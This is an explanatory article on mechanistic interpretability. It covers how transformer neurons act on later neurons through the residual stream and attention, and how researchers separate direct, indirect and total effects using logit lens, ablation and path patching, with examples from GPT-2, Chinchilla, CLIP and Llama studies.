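# How neurons in earlier transformer layers activate neurons in later layers

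## Neurons, the residual stream and the two roles a neuron can play

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It processes text through a stack of layers and then predicts what comes next. The layers contain tens or hundreds of thousands of small computing units called neurons. A neuron can change the prediction in two ways: it can directly make some words more likely and others less likely, or it can activate neurons in later layers that do so. A neuron that works in the second way may look irrelevant to anyone who inspects only its direct effect on the output. Tracing these indirect effects is a task for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into computations a person can follow.

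### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still commonly study, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token of the input. This vector has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest, and its length stays the same throughout the model.

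*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual transformer design in full. Each layer has an attention part followed by an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"; many papers say "feed-forward network" or FFN). The attention part consists of several parallel heads. At each token position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones by comparing a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each source position. It then forms a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions and adds the result at the current position. A "value" vector carries the content from each source position. Papers on neurons also use "query", "key" and "value" in a different sense. The MLP part treats every position separately, so only attention can carry information from one token to another.

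Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this the centre of their description and called the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, the stream at a given position is a plain sum:

x = embedding + the outputs of all earlier attention heads + the outputs of all earlier MLP layers

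GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the position, and many models add constant bias terms. The sum is exact, and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) uses it to split the input of any component into contributions from identifiable earlier components. "Reading" from the stream only means multiplying it by some weights, and "writing" to it only means adding a vector.

A vector that layer 3 adds to the residual stream is still part of the sum at layer 20, unless something in between adds its negative, so a component can affect another one many layers later without help from the layers between. All components add to the same few hundred or few thousand dimensions, rather than having separate connections to each other. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer model, with the usual four neurons per stream dimension in each layer, the neurons up to that point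 outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one. The directions these neurons write in therefore have to overlap.

Before each attention or MLP part, current models normalize the copy of the stream that the part will use, leaving the stream itself unchanged. Layer normalization (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Llama 2 and many other models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Normalization is not quite linear because the divisor depends on the whole vector, but an analyst who treats the divisor as a constant can fold the rest into the neighbouring weights. Most formulas in this field rely on that simplification.

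After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector u for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of u with the normalized stream is that token's logit, or raw score. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum if the normalization divisor is again held constant, and every head and every MLP layer contributes a separate, signed amount to it.

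A token's logit and probability can move in opposite directions. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) gives a toy case with four tokens whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so that the fourth token has a probability of 0.64. Adding 3 to the first logit and 1 to each of the others raises the fourth token's logit but lowers its probability to 0.53, because the first token's logit rises more. Adding 6 to the first logit and 4 to each of the others instead gives the same probabilities, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For this reason, many experiments track the difference between two logits, such as those of a right and a wrong answer, rather than one logit alone.

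### What a neuron computes

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. In the plain version it has two weight vectors, both as long as the stream: a read direction r and a write direction w. Let x now stand for the normalized stream at some position. The neuron's activation is

a = g(r·x)

and the neuron adds a·w, the number a times the vector w, to the stream at that position. The function g is a fixed nonlinearity. The simplest choice, ReLU, returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise; GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed relative. So the neuron responds strongly when the stream points along r, and it responds with more or less of the same vector every time. Training fixes r and w. Only a varies from one input to the next.

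An MLP layer's output is the sum of a·w over its neurons, plus a bias in some models. The neurons in a layer all receive the same x, so they cannot affect each other. They can only affect neurons in later layers. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, about 37,000 in all, and Llama-7B has 32 layers of 11,008, about 350,000 in all.

Llama, OLMo, Gemma and most other recent open models use gated neurons. A gated neuron has two read directions, and Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe its activation as a product:

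a = Swish(r_gate·x) × (r_in·x)

Swish(z), also called SiLU (as in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026)), is z times the logistic function of z. It is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z, with a shallow dip below zero in between. A gated linear unit that uses Swish is called SwiGLU. Gemma uses GELU instead, which gives GeGLU.

When the gate is open and the second factor, r_in·x, is strongly negative, the activation is also strongly negative, and the neuron subtracts w from the stream instead of adding it. A plain ReLU neuron can only add w. Gerstner and Schütze also note that reversing the signs of r_in and w together leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of a gated neuron's write direction can therefore be interpreted only together with the sign of the activation.

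Some studies also use the word "neuron" for parts of attention heads. Yu and Ananiadou split each head's output the same way into attention neurons, each with a column of the head's output matrix as its write direction and the matching row of the head's value matrix as its read direction. Unlike MLP neurons, attention neurons can take their input from an earlier position, and the attention weight scales what they add to the residual stream.

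### The logit lens

The write direction is a vector in the same space as the stream, so multiplying it by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens get high scores. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the general technique, called the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020) by applying GPT-2's unembedding to the stream halfway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) applied the unembedding to the write directions of single neurons in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*.

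For a token with unembedding vector u, the neuron's contribution to the logit is a × (u·w). *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) separates the two factors. The dot product u·w is a static score that can be computed from the weights without running the model. Sorting the vocabulary by this score gives one list of tokens whose logits the neuron raises and another of tokens whose logits it lowers. The activation a scales all the scores equally, and a negative a reverses the neuron's effect on both lists. To account for the final normalization, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, first subtract the mean from w and multiply it by the final layer's gain.

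The lens has a weak point in early layers because it assumes that a direction means the same thing there as it does at the end of the model. Geva, Schuster and colleagues themselves called this assumption naive.

A second limit matters more for chains of neurons, and it would remain even if the first disappeared. The lens compares w only with the unembedding vectors. Suppose the stream has three dimensions, every token's unembedding vector has a zero in the third place, and a neuron's write direction is (0, 0, 1). The neuron's score is zero for every token, but a later neuron with the read direction (0, 0, 1) still receives everything the first one added, and it can write in any direction. Real vocabularies have far more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so exact zeros will rarely occur, and the lens will nearly always return a ranked list of tokens. The list doesn't show which later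 neurons respond to the same write. Even if the list is clean, with only French cities for instance, the neuron may still matter mostly through the responses of later neurons.

### Trigger and writer

These two routes to the output correspond to two roles. A component acts as a trigger when it affects the output by changing the activations of later components (its indirect effect), and as a writer when it changes the output scores directly (its direct effect). A trigger has a write direction like any other neuron, and it changes later activations by adding to the residual stream.

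Whether a neuron is a writer or a trigger depends on the output being considered, such as the logit of one token, at one position, on one prompt. If a neuron's write direction has a large dot product with the unembedding vector for "Paris" and also lies along the read direction of a later neuron that raises "France", the first neuron is a writer for the "Paris" logit and a trigger for the "France" logit. On another prompt, the rest of the residual stream may keep the later neuron's input far below zero, where the activation function is flat, so the first neuron doesn't trigger it even though the weights are the same. A neuron can also be both a writer and a trigger for the same output, and its two contributions may have opposite signs.

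Papers use other names for these parts, and sometimes the same name for different things. The oldest set comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues, who compared the MLP layer to a key–value memory and called the read direction a "key", the write direction a "value" and the activation a "memory coefficient". Yu and Ananiadou call the two vectors "subkey" and "subvalue". *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), however, uses "keys" for the activations. Oh and colleagues call the read direction a "reader" and the write direction a "writer", so every neuron has a writer, whatever role it plays. Their labels for whole neurons are closer to the two roles. A "logit couple" moves the next-token logits, while a "stream couple" reaches later read directions without moving the logits.

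The most common names for the two roles are "value neuron" for a writer and "query neuron" for a trigger. Both come from Yu and Ananiadou, who rank candidate query neurons by how well their write directions match a value neuron's read direction. The names extend the memory comparison. If a later neuron's read direction is a key, the stream is the query that the model compares with it, and an earlier neuron that adds to the stream supplies part of that query. This sense of "query" is unrelated to the query vectors inside attention heads. Yu and Ananiadou's equations also contain attention query matrices, but a query neuron is not a row or column of one of them, and it may be in an MLP layer, which has no attention queries.

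### Ablation and activation patching

The lens uses either the weights alone or the weights and one activation. Researchers intervene on the running model to find out whether a neuron affects an output.

Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with another value and measuring how much the output changes. The replacement may be zero, the neuron's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on some other input. The choice affects the result. For example, if a neuron's activation is normally never near zero, setting it to zero puts the later layers in a state that doesn't normally occur.

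Activation patching replaces an activation with one recorded on a second prompt that differs from the first in one chosen respect. For example, an experimenter might run the model on "Rome is in" but insert an MLP output recorded on "Paris is in". If the prediction switched from Italy to France, that would show that the inserted vector carried the information the model needed to tell the two apart. In both patching and ablation, the model recomputes everything after the intervention, so the measured change combines the altered component's direct effect on the logits with the effects of later components' responses.

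## How one neuron activates another, and how its effect divides

Let A and B be two MLP neurons at the same token position, with A in an earlier layer than B. A adds a_A·w_A to the stream that B reads, so one of the terms in B's input comes from A.

### The link formula

Let s be the stream at the point where B's layer reads it, and let σ be the number by which normalization divides it. If r_B already includes the constant parts of normalization, such as the gain, then B's input (apart from any bias) is

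z_B = (s·r_B) / σ = [a_A(w_A·r_B) + the contributions of all other earlier components] / σ

Treating σ as a constant and leaving it out gives A's contribution to B's input:

a_A(w_A·r_B)

This has the same form as a neuron's contribution to a logit, a(u·w), with B's read direction in place of a token's unembedding vector. The dot product w_A·r_B depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. If it is large, A can affect B strongly, but A contributes nothing to B on prompts where A is inactive. The formula leaves out A's effects on B through a third neuron between them.

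The change in B's activation depends on what B's input would have been without A. Suppose B is a ReLU neuron and A adds 1.2 to its input. If the other contributions sum to −5, B stays at zero and the link has no effect. If they sum to +5, B's activation rises by the full 1.2. If they sum to −0.2, the first 0.2 only brings the input up to zero, so the activation rises by 1.0. GELU is smooth at zero but nearly flat for strongly negative inputs, so a link has almost no effect there either.

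If w_A·r_B is negative, a positive activation of A lowers B's input. This can still raise the target logit, if B lowers that logit. Suppose the dot product is −0.6, A's activation is 2, B's other inputs sum to 2.0, and B lowers the logit by 1.5 per unit of activation. A then reduces B's activation from 2.0 to 0.8, which changes B's contribution to the logit from −3.0 to −1.2 and so raises the logit by 1.8. If B's other inputs had summed to only 0.5, A could only have reduced B to zero, and the gain would have been 0.75. A gated neuron can also have a negative activation. If a_A is negative, a negative dot product raises B's input.

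If B itself is gated, A reaches it in two places. It adds a_A(w_A·r_gate) to the gate's input and a_A(w_A·r_in) to the other factor. Call these two amounts g and i, and let G and I be what the rest of the stream supplies. The change in B's activation is then

Swish(G + g) × (I + i) − Swish(G) × I

When the gate is nearly closed, for example at G = −10, adding 5 to the second factor changes B's activation by only about 0.002. The effect of each contribution can also depend entirely on the other. If G and I are both zero, and A adds 2 to the gate and 1 to the second factor, B's activation becomes about 1.76, whereas either contribution alone would have left it at zero. One dot product is therefore not enough to describe a link into a gated neuron.

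### A worked example

The following example ignores normalization and uses a plain ReLU neuron for B. A has an activation of 2 and lowers the target logit by 0.25 per unit of activation, so its direct effect on the logit is −0.5. Someone who applied the logit lens only to A's write direction would conclude that A weakly suppresses the target token.

The dot product w_A·r_B is 0.6, so A adds 1.2 to B's input. B's other inputs sum to −0.2, so B would be inactive without A. With A, B's input and activation are both 1.0. B raises the target logit by 1.5 per unit of activation, so A's indirect effect through B is +1.5. Adding A's direct effect of −0.5 gives a total effect of +1.0, so A raises the target logit overall.

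Researchers often estimate such effects with a gradient, because running the model again for every neuron takes a lot of compute. The gradient is the slope of the logit with respect to A's activation, and the estimate is this slope times the change in activation. When A and B are both active, the slope along the route through B is 0.6 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.9, where the 1 is the slope of ReLU above zero. Multiplying this by A's activation of 2 gives an indirect effect of 1.8, but the true effect is 1.5. The estimate is too high because it counts all 1.2 units of input as raising B's activation, when the first 0.2 only brought B to its threshold. Those 0.2 units add 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 to the estimate.

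The error is worse if the gradient comes from a run in which A is inactive. B's input is then −0.2, where ReLU is flat, so the estimated indirect effect is zero. The estimated total effect is −0.5, which has the wrong sign. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies flat regions like this as one of two common reasons why gradient estimates miss important components.

Their other reason is that direct and indirect effects can cancel. If a neuron's direct effect is −10 and its indirect effect is +11, the total is +1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 9% too low, the estimated total is about 0.01, a hundredth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. Among the MLP nodes whose estimates improved most, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large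 as their total effects, so their indirect effects must have cancelled most of the direct ones.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, take their definitions of these effects from causal inference and treat the network itself as the causal model. Let Y be the output of interest, such as one logit on one prompt. Z is the component under study, and an experimenter changes its value from z to z′. Write m(z) for the values that the later components take when the model computes them with Z at z, and Y(z, m) for the output when Z writes z and the later components have the values m. Then

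total effect = Y(z′, m(z′)) − Y(z, m(z))

direct effect = Y(z′, m(z)) − Y(z, m(z))

indirect effect = Y(z, m(z′)) − Y(z, m(z))

In the example, z is an activation of 0 for A and z′ is an activation of 2. The four combinations are:

| A's own write to the logit | B's activation | Logit, relative to the run without A |
|---|---|---|
| absent | 0 | 0 |
| present | 0 | −0.5 (direct effect) |
| absent | 1.0 | +1.5 (indirect effect) |
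| present | 1.0 | +1.0 (total effect) |

An ablation makes the opposite change, from 2 to 0, which reverses all the signs. McGrath and colleagues' formula for the indirect effect differs from the one above in that it uses the later components' values from a different prompt. Those values may differ for reasons unrelated to Z, whereas m(z′) includes only the responses to the change in Z.

A component can have a direct effect on a prediction only if it writes at the position where the model makes that prediction. If it writes at an earlier position, its influence has to pass through at least one attention head, so its entire effect is indirect. The same neuron may therefore have a direct effect at the last token and none a few tokens earlier.

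To see when the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, subtract them both from it:

total − direct − indirect = Y(z′, m(z′)) − Y(z′, m(z)) − Y(z, m(z′)) + Y(z, m(z))

The right-hand side is zero whenever Y is the sum of one term that depends on Z and another that depends on the later components. A logit has this form if the divisor of the final normalization stays constant. This holds however nonlinear the layers between Z and the output are, because the indirect effect already includes their effects.

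The separate effects don't add up to the total effect when measured in probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the target starts at a probability of 0.5. Separately, lowering its logit by 0.5 reduces the probability by 0.12, and raising it by 1.5 increases the probability by 0.32. These changes add up to 0.20, but the total effect, from a logit change of +1.0, is 0.23. Effects on logits also don't add up if the final divisor changes between runs. McGrath and colleagues avoid this by keeping the divisor from the original run.

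If the indirect effect is divided further by route, the parts may not add up to the whole, even for a logit with a constant divisor. Suppose A adds 0.6 to the input of a late neuron D through B and another 0.6 through a neuron C, while D's other inputs sum to −1. The two routes together give D an activation of 0.2, but either route alone leaves it inactive. An experimenter who adds either route alone to a run without A will therefore measure no effect, while one who removes either route alone from a run with A will measure the whole effect.

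The total effects of different neurons also can't be added together. In the worked example, A's total effect is +1.0 and B's is +1.5, yet ablating both lowers the logit by only 1.0. B's contribution counts towards both totals because it depends on A. Direct effects don't overlap in this way and, with the final divisor held constant, they sum to the logit. They therefore split the final score into separate contributions, but they don't show what activated the late neurons.

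### How to measure each effect

Ordinary ablation or activation patching gives the total effect, because the model recomputes everything after the altered neuron.

An experimenter can calculate a neuron's direct effect on a logit without running the model a second time. If the neuron's activation changes from a to a′, the direct effect is (a′ − a)(w·u)/σ, where σ is now the divisor of the final normalization and u includes that normalization's gain. For other outputs, such as a probability, the experimenter can measure the direct effect by direct-path patching, which changes the neuron's contribution only in the final sum that the model turns into logits. The later layers still receive the neuron's original contribution, so they behave as before.

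For a logit, the indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect. Researchers can also measure it separately by recording how later components respond to the altered neuron, then imposing those responses on a run in which the neuron's own write is unchanged.

None of this identifies which later neuron carried the effect. Path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced in a study of GPT-2 small, can do so. For the route from A through B to the output, the steps are:

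1. Run the model on the original prompt and store the activations.
2. Choose a new activation for A, either zero or its value on a second prompt.
3. Recalculate B's activation after subtracting A's old contribution from B's input and adding the new one. Leave A's contribution to every other component alone.
4. Run the original prompt again with A unchanged but B at its new activation, and compare the output with that of the first run.

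In the worked example, setting A to zero only along this route turns B off and lowers the logit by 1.5, while A's direct effect of −0.5 doesn't change. The third step works because B's input before normalization is a plain sum. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, where they describe the same replacement for whole heads and MLP layers.

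The result depends on which other components the experimenter freezes. If the experimenter recomputes the layers after B in the fourth step, the measurement includes all of B's effects, including those through later neurons it activates. *Interpretability in the Wild* froze the attention heads between a sender and a receiver but recomputed the MLPs. Its "direct" effect of one head on another therefore includes effects that pass through MLP neurons, so this setup is unsuitable for studying those neurons.

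Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, treated the MLP layers as separate steps on a path. They gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and measured how much more probability the model gave to two-digit endings above 32 than to the rest. For the patches, they used activations from the same sentences with 01 as the starting year. Late MLP layers turned out to be important, and the researchers patched three of them separately along the direct path and along the paths through later MLPs:

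| MLP layer | Drop in performance, direct path | Drop in performance, through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

Layer 8 affected the output mainly through later layers, while layer 10 affected it mainly directly. MLP 11 is in the last layer, so it can only act directly. This is consistent with the earlier logit lens results, in which the outputs of layers 9 and 10 favoured precisely the years after the starting year, but layer 8's output showed no such pattern. Because the measure is a difference in probabilities, the two columns need not add up to the effect of patching both kinds of path at once.

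Hanna and colleagues then patched each of layer 10's 3,072 neurons, but only along the direct path to the logits. Most had almost no effect, so few neurons in the layer directly contribute much to the answer. The others may still matter, because a neuron that affects the answer by activating neurons in layer 11 would also have scored near zero.

*Interpretability in the Wild* applied path patching to one sender at a time. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. Writing out the computation in full gives

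f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path from input to output, so an experimenter can feed the original prompt into the paths hypothesized to be important and a different prompt into all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output stays the same. In causal inference terms, this procedure measures a natural indirect effect for a single mediator and a path-specific effect for chosen paths.

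Each additional attention part or MLP doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 12 of each, which makes about 17 million paths even if each part counts as one unit, so no one can patch them all. Choosing a few by hand can leave out much of the effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a standard account of how a two-layer model without MLPs repeats a word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. The paths in the simplest version explained 28.2% of the effect, and adding more paths through first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%.

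### The Chinchilla multiple-choice study

In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues compared direct and total effects in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer. Most earlier work of this kind had used models as small as GPT-2. The researchers used multiple-choice questions from six subjects in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to study how the model selects the letter A, B, C or D once it has identified the correct answer.

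The researchers first calculated every component's direct effect on the correct letter's logit, relative to the average of the four letters, over 128 prompts. Forty-five components (32 attention heads and 13 whole MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effects. When the researchers inserted the activations of all 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the right letter for the first question, so together these components carried most of the information about the answer.

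The researchers next patched the 45 components one at a time and measured their total effects, which matched the direct effects only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers had no satisfactory explanation, but suggested that later layers might reduce logits that were too high. They also suggested that mixing activations from two prompts, or holding the final divisor constant, might have distorted the results.

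By contrast, head 18 in layer 24 had a small direct effect and a very large total effect. It attends from the last token to the text of the correct answer and copies information from there. Path patching traced this information to the queries of a group of later heads, which attend to the correct letter and raise its logit. Of all the components tested, head 18 had the clearest and most consistent influence on those queries. One of those later heads, head 62 in layer 40, had the largest direct effect in the model. In the terms used here, the layer 24 head is a trigger and the layer 40 head is a writer.

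The study provides little evidence of how common triggers are. The researchers selected the 45 components by their direct effects, which excluded any trigger with a negligible direct effect. They also treated each MLP layer as one unit and left its neurons for later work. The total effects varied widely from prompt to prompt, and almost all were negative when the correct answer was B, which the researchers could not explain.

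### What later work has added

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family and found that, for most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. Later layers partly compensated for ablations, which is a form of self-repair. They also found that late MLP layers often lower the score of the most likely token, and lower it less when attention layers that promote that token are ablated. This fits the suggestion that later layers reduce high logits in the 70-billion-parameter model, although McGrath and colleagues tested a smaller model on a different task, recalling facts.

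More recent work suggests another reason for caution about the total effects in the Chinchilla study. Patching between two prompts can go in either direction. In noising, the experimenter runs the model on the normal prompt and inserts an activation from the altered one. In denoising, the normal activation goes into a run on the altered prompt. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two measure different quantities. (They call both of them indirect effects, meaning the effect of the prompt that passes through a component. This includes the component's own write to the logits, so it corresponds to a total effect as defined above.)

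In the worked example, noising and denoising can give A very different effects. Suppose the altered prompt leaves A inactive and also lowers B's other inputs from −0.2 to −1.5. Noising removes A from the normal run, where B depends on A, and gives A an effect of +1.0. Denoising inserts A into the altered run, but B's input rises only to −0.3, so B stays inactive and A's effect is −0.5. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the difference of 1.5 the interaction between A and the rest of the model. The interaction is zero if the change of prompt affects only A or only the rest of the model, or if the later layers respond to the two changes additively.

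They tested attention heads in GPT-2 small on completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. When the altered prompt swapped the names, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.919. When it used three different names, so that no name appeared twice, the correlation dropped to 0.509, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Nine heads in GPT-2 small detect the repeated name and pass its position on to later heads. All nine ranked among the top 26 of the model's 144 heads by noising, but only one did by denoising. These heads act largely as triggers, and the later heads they support have little information to use on a prompt without a repeated name.

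Lieberum and colleagues used denoising, and the two prompts in each pair were separate exam questions, which differed much more than two versions of a sentence with different names. Noising might therefore have ranked the 45 components differently.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also ablated heads in pairs. In the worked example, A and B have total effects of +1.0 and +1.5 but a joint effect of only +1.0, so their interaction is −1.5. Two components in a chain should show a negative interaction, because removing either one makes the other less useful. All 36 pairs formed by the nine position-tracking heads and the four later heads that use their information had negative interactions, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. A negative interaction doesn't prove that two components form a chain, because two neurons that must both be active to activate a third would also produce one. Only path patching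 from one component to the other can distinguish the two cases.

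## Links that pass through attention or normalization

The dot product w_A·r_B describes what B receives when A's write arrives unaltered at the same token position. But A can affect B even when this dot product is zero. An attention head can copy A's write to another token and change its direction, or A can change which tokens the head attends to. A can also change the divisor that normalization applies to everything B reads.

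### Copying a write to another token

Suppose A writes at position i and B reads at a later position q. A head h between them attends from q to i with weight α_h(q,i). The head multiplies the vector at i by its value matrix and then by its output matrix. Call the product of these two matrices M_h. It is the same on every prompt. Because both multiplications are linear, the head's output contains a separate term for each component that wrote at i, and A's contribution to B's input through this head is

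a_A(i) × α_h(q,i) × (r_B·M_h w_A)

Like the simple link formula, this formula treats normalization divisors as constants and leaves them out. There are now two, one at position i, where the head reads, and one at position q, where B reads. If A is active at several positions, their contributions add up, as do the contributions of different heads. These heads can be in any layer after A's, up to and including B's, because attention comes before the MLP within a layer.

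For example, suppose A's write direction is (1, 0, 0) and B's read direction is (0, 0, 1), so their dot product is zero. If the head's matrix turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 1), then r_B·M_h w_A is 1. With an activation of 2 for A and an attention weight of 0.6, A adds 1.2 to B's input, as much as in the worked example above. A head can also attend from a token to itself, so this route can link two neurons at the same token.

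An analyst can calculate the last factor from the weights alone, but it has a separate value for every combination of A, head and B. In GPT-2 small, a single layer of 12 heads between two MLP layers gives about 113 million combinations.

The formula treats the attention weights from one run of the model as fixed, so it describes what the head copies but not why the head attends where it does. If A helped increase the head's attention to position i, the head also copies more of what other components wrote there, and the formula omits this effect of A.

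### Second-order effects in CLIP

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, used the copying formula to study neurons in an image-text model. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and OpenAI trained them together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "A photo of a dog" and picks the closest. The image encoder is a transformer whose tokens are patches of the picture, plus a "class token". The encoder's output is the final vector at the class token, multiplied by a projection matrix P.

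The output depends only on the class token, so whatever a neuron writes at the image patches has no direct effect on it. Neurons also write at the class token itself, but earlier work had found that the direct effects of CLIP's MLP layers were almost the same for every image, and a constant contribution can't help the model tell images apart. Gandelsman and colleagues accepted this finding without explaining it. Most of the direct contributions came from late attention layers, so they studied what neurons contribute through those layers.

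They defined a neuron's second-order effect on an image as the sum, over all later heads h and all positions i, of

a_A(i) × α_h(class token, i) × P M_h w_A

This is the copying formula with P in place of B's read direction. The result is a vector in the space that images and text share. It covers every route that passes through exactly one later head and then goes straight to the output. In the experiments, the researchers also included layer normalization's scaling, using the divisor the model had calculated for each image.

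To measure how much second-order effects matter, the researchers replaced those of all neurons in a layer with their averages over about 5,000 images. They then tested the model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In a 12-layer version of CLIP called ViT-B-32, accuracy dropped most when they did this to layers 8 to 10, which come just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. In a larger version, the biggest drop was smaller and the effects were spread over more layers.

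For layer 9, they compared this with ordinary mean ablation of the same neurons. (They call the result the indirect effect, but it corresponds to the total effect as defined above.)

| What the researchers averaged out in layer 9 | Accuracy afterwards | Variance along the main direction |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order effects | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Activations, with later layers recomputed | 52.3% | 11.0% |

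Ordinary ablation also removes the copied contributions, but it did much less damage. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair in later layers. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show what compensated for the loss, because ordinary ablation changes the queries, keys and MLP activations of every later layer at once.

The right-hand column measures how closely a neuron's effects on different images follow a single direction. When the researchers replaced each second-order effect with its component along that direction plus a constant, accuracy hardly changed. The directions they discarded account for about half the variance in layer 9, so most of that variance had little to do with classification. The effects were also sparse, with each neuron having a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images.

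Since the directions lie in the shared space, they could be described in words. One layer 9 neuron, for example, had a direction that pointed towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet". The researchers tested these descriptions by using them to make pictures that would mislead the model. For a pair of classes, they took the 100 neurons whose directions best separated the two and generated pictures from captions containing those neurons' words. For dogs and deer, CLIP misclassified an average of 22.7 pictures out of 100. The average was 6.3 when the words were based on ordinary ablation effects and 0.3 when they came from random neurons. The method worked less often for the other four pairs of classes, with between 5.3 and 8.0 pictures misclassified.

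The copying formula also applies to language models, with a token's unembedding vector or a later neuron's read direction in place of P, except that language-model heads can copy only to the same or a later token. The near-constant direct effects don't occur in language models, because a language model predicts a token at every position and a neuron can write to an output wherever it is active. MLP 10 in Hanna and colleagues' study acted mainly in this way. The sparsity and the range of important layers were also found in CLIP and would need separate tests in language models. Gandelsman and colleagues left out the effects of neurons on other neurons, so their results don't show how often one neuron affects another through attention.

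### Changing where a head attends

The CLIP study also ignored what neurons do to queries and keys. To score position i, a head takes the dot product of the query vector from q, here called Q, with the key vector from i, and divides it by the square root of the vectors' length d. Softmax then turns the scores of all positions into weights. The key vector is the normalized stream at i multiplied by the head's key matrix W_K. So if Q is fixed, the score is a sum over everything that earlier components wrote at i, and A's part of it is

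a_A(i) × (Q·W_K w_A) / √d

This resembles the link formula, but the direction w_A has to match depends on Q, and therefore on the prompt. If A writes at q instead, it changes the query and so can change the scores of all positions.

As with logits, only the differences between scores matter. Suppose a head can attend to two positions with equal scores, so that each has a weight of 0.5. Adding 2 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged, but if A adds 2 to only one, that position's weight rises to 0.88. The head then copies more of everything at that position, which can activate B even if M_h maps A's own write to zero.

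Elhage and colleagues named these routes after the head's three inputs: value composition for copying, and key and query composition for changes in attention. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes a method that traces all three backwards from the output after a single run of the model. They tested it on the two-name sentences from *Interpretability in the Wild*, for which path patching had already established how certain heads affect others. In GPT-2 small, the method recovered the three known connections and identified whether each ran through queries, keys or values. It also ranked the correct name as the most important input token on 97% of prompts. The three connections all run from one head to another, so recovering them doesn't show whether the method works on links that start at an MLP neuron.

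### Attention sinks

Work on attention sinks provides evidence that MLP writes can redirect attention. In many transformers, heads give a large share of their attention to one token, usually the first, regardless of its meaning. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing the output of LLaMA3 8B's first MLP layer, only at the beginning-of-text token, removed the attention sinks at every depth of the model.

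In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how this works in Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the second MLP layer writes extreme values into a few dimensions of the stream at a small number of tokens. These values stay there until the second-to-last MLP layer cancels them by writing the opposite values. The neurons responsible are gated, and their two read directions are nearly parallel. Swish is almost linear when the gate's input is large and positive, so the activation is roughly proportional to the square of r·x.

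Normalization then removes most of the variation in these tokens across prompts. If a residual stream has 4,096 entries, one of them 1,000 and the rest 1 or −1, RMSNorm reduces the large entry to about 64 and the others to about 0.06, a sixteenth of what they would be without the large entry. Later heads therefore receive nearly the same input from these tokens in every prompt, and their nearly constant keys can serve as sinks.

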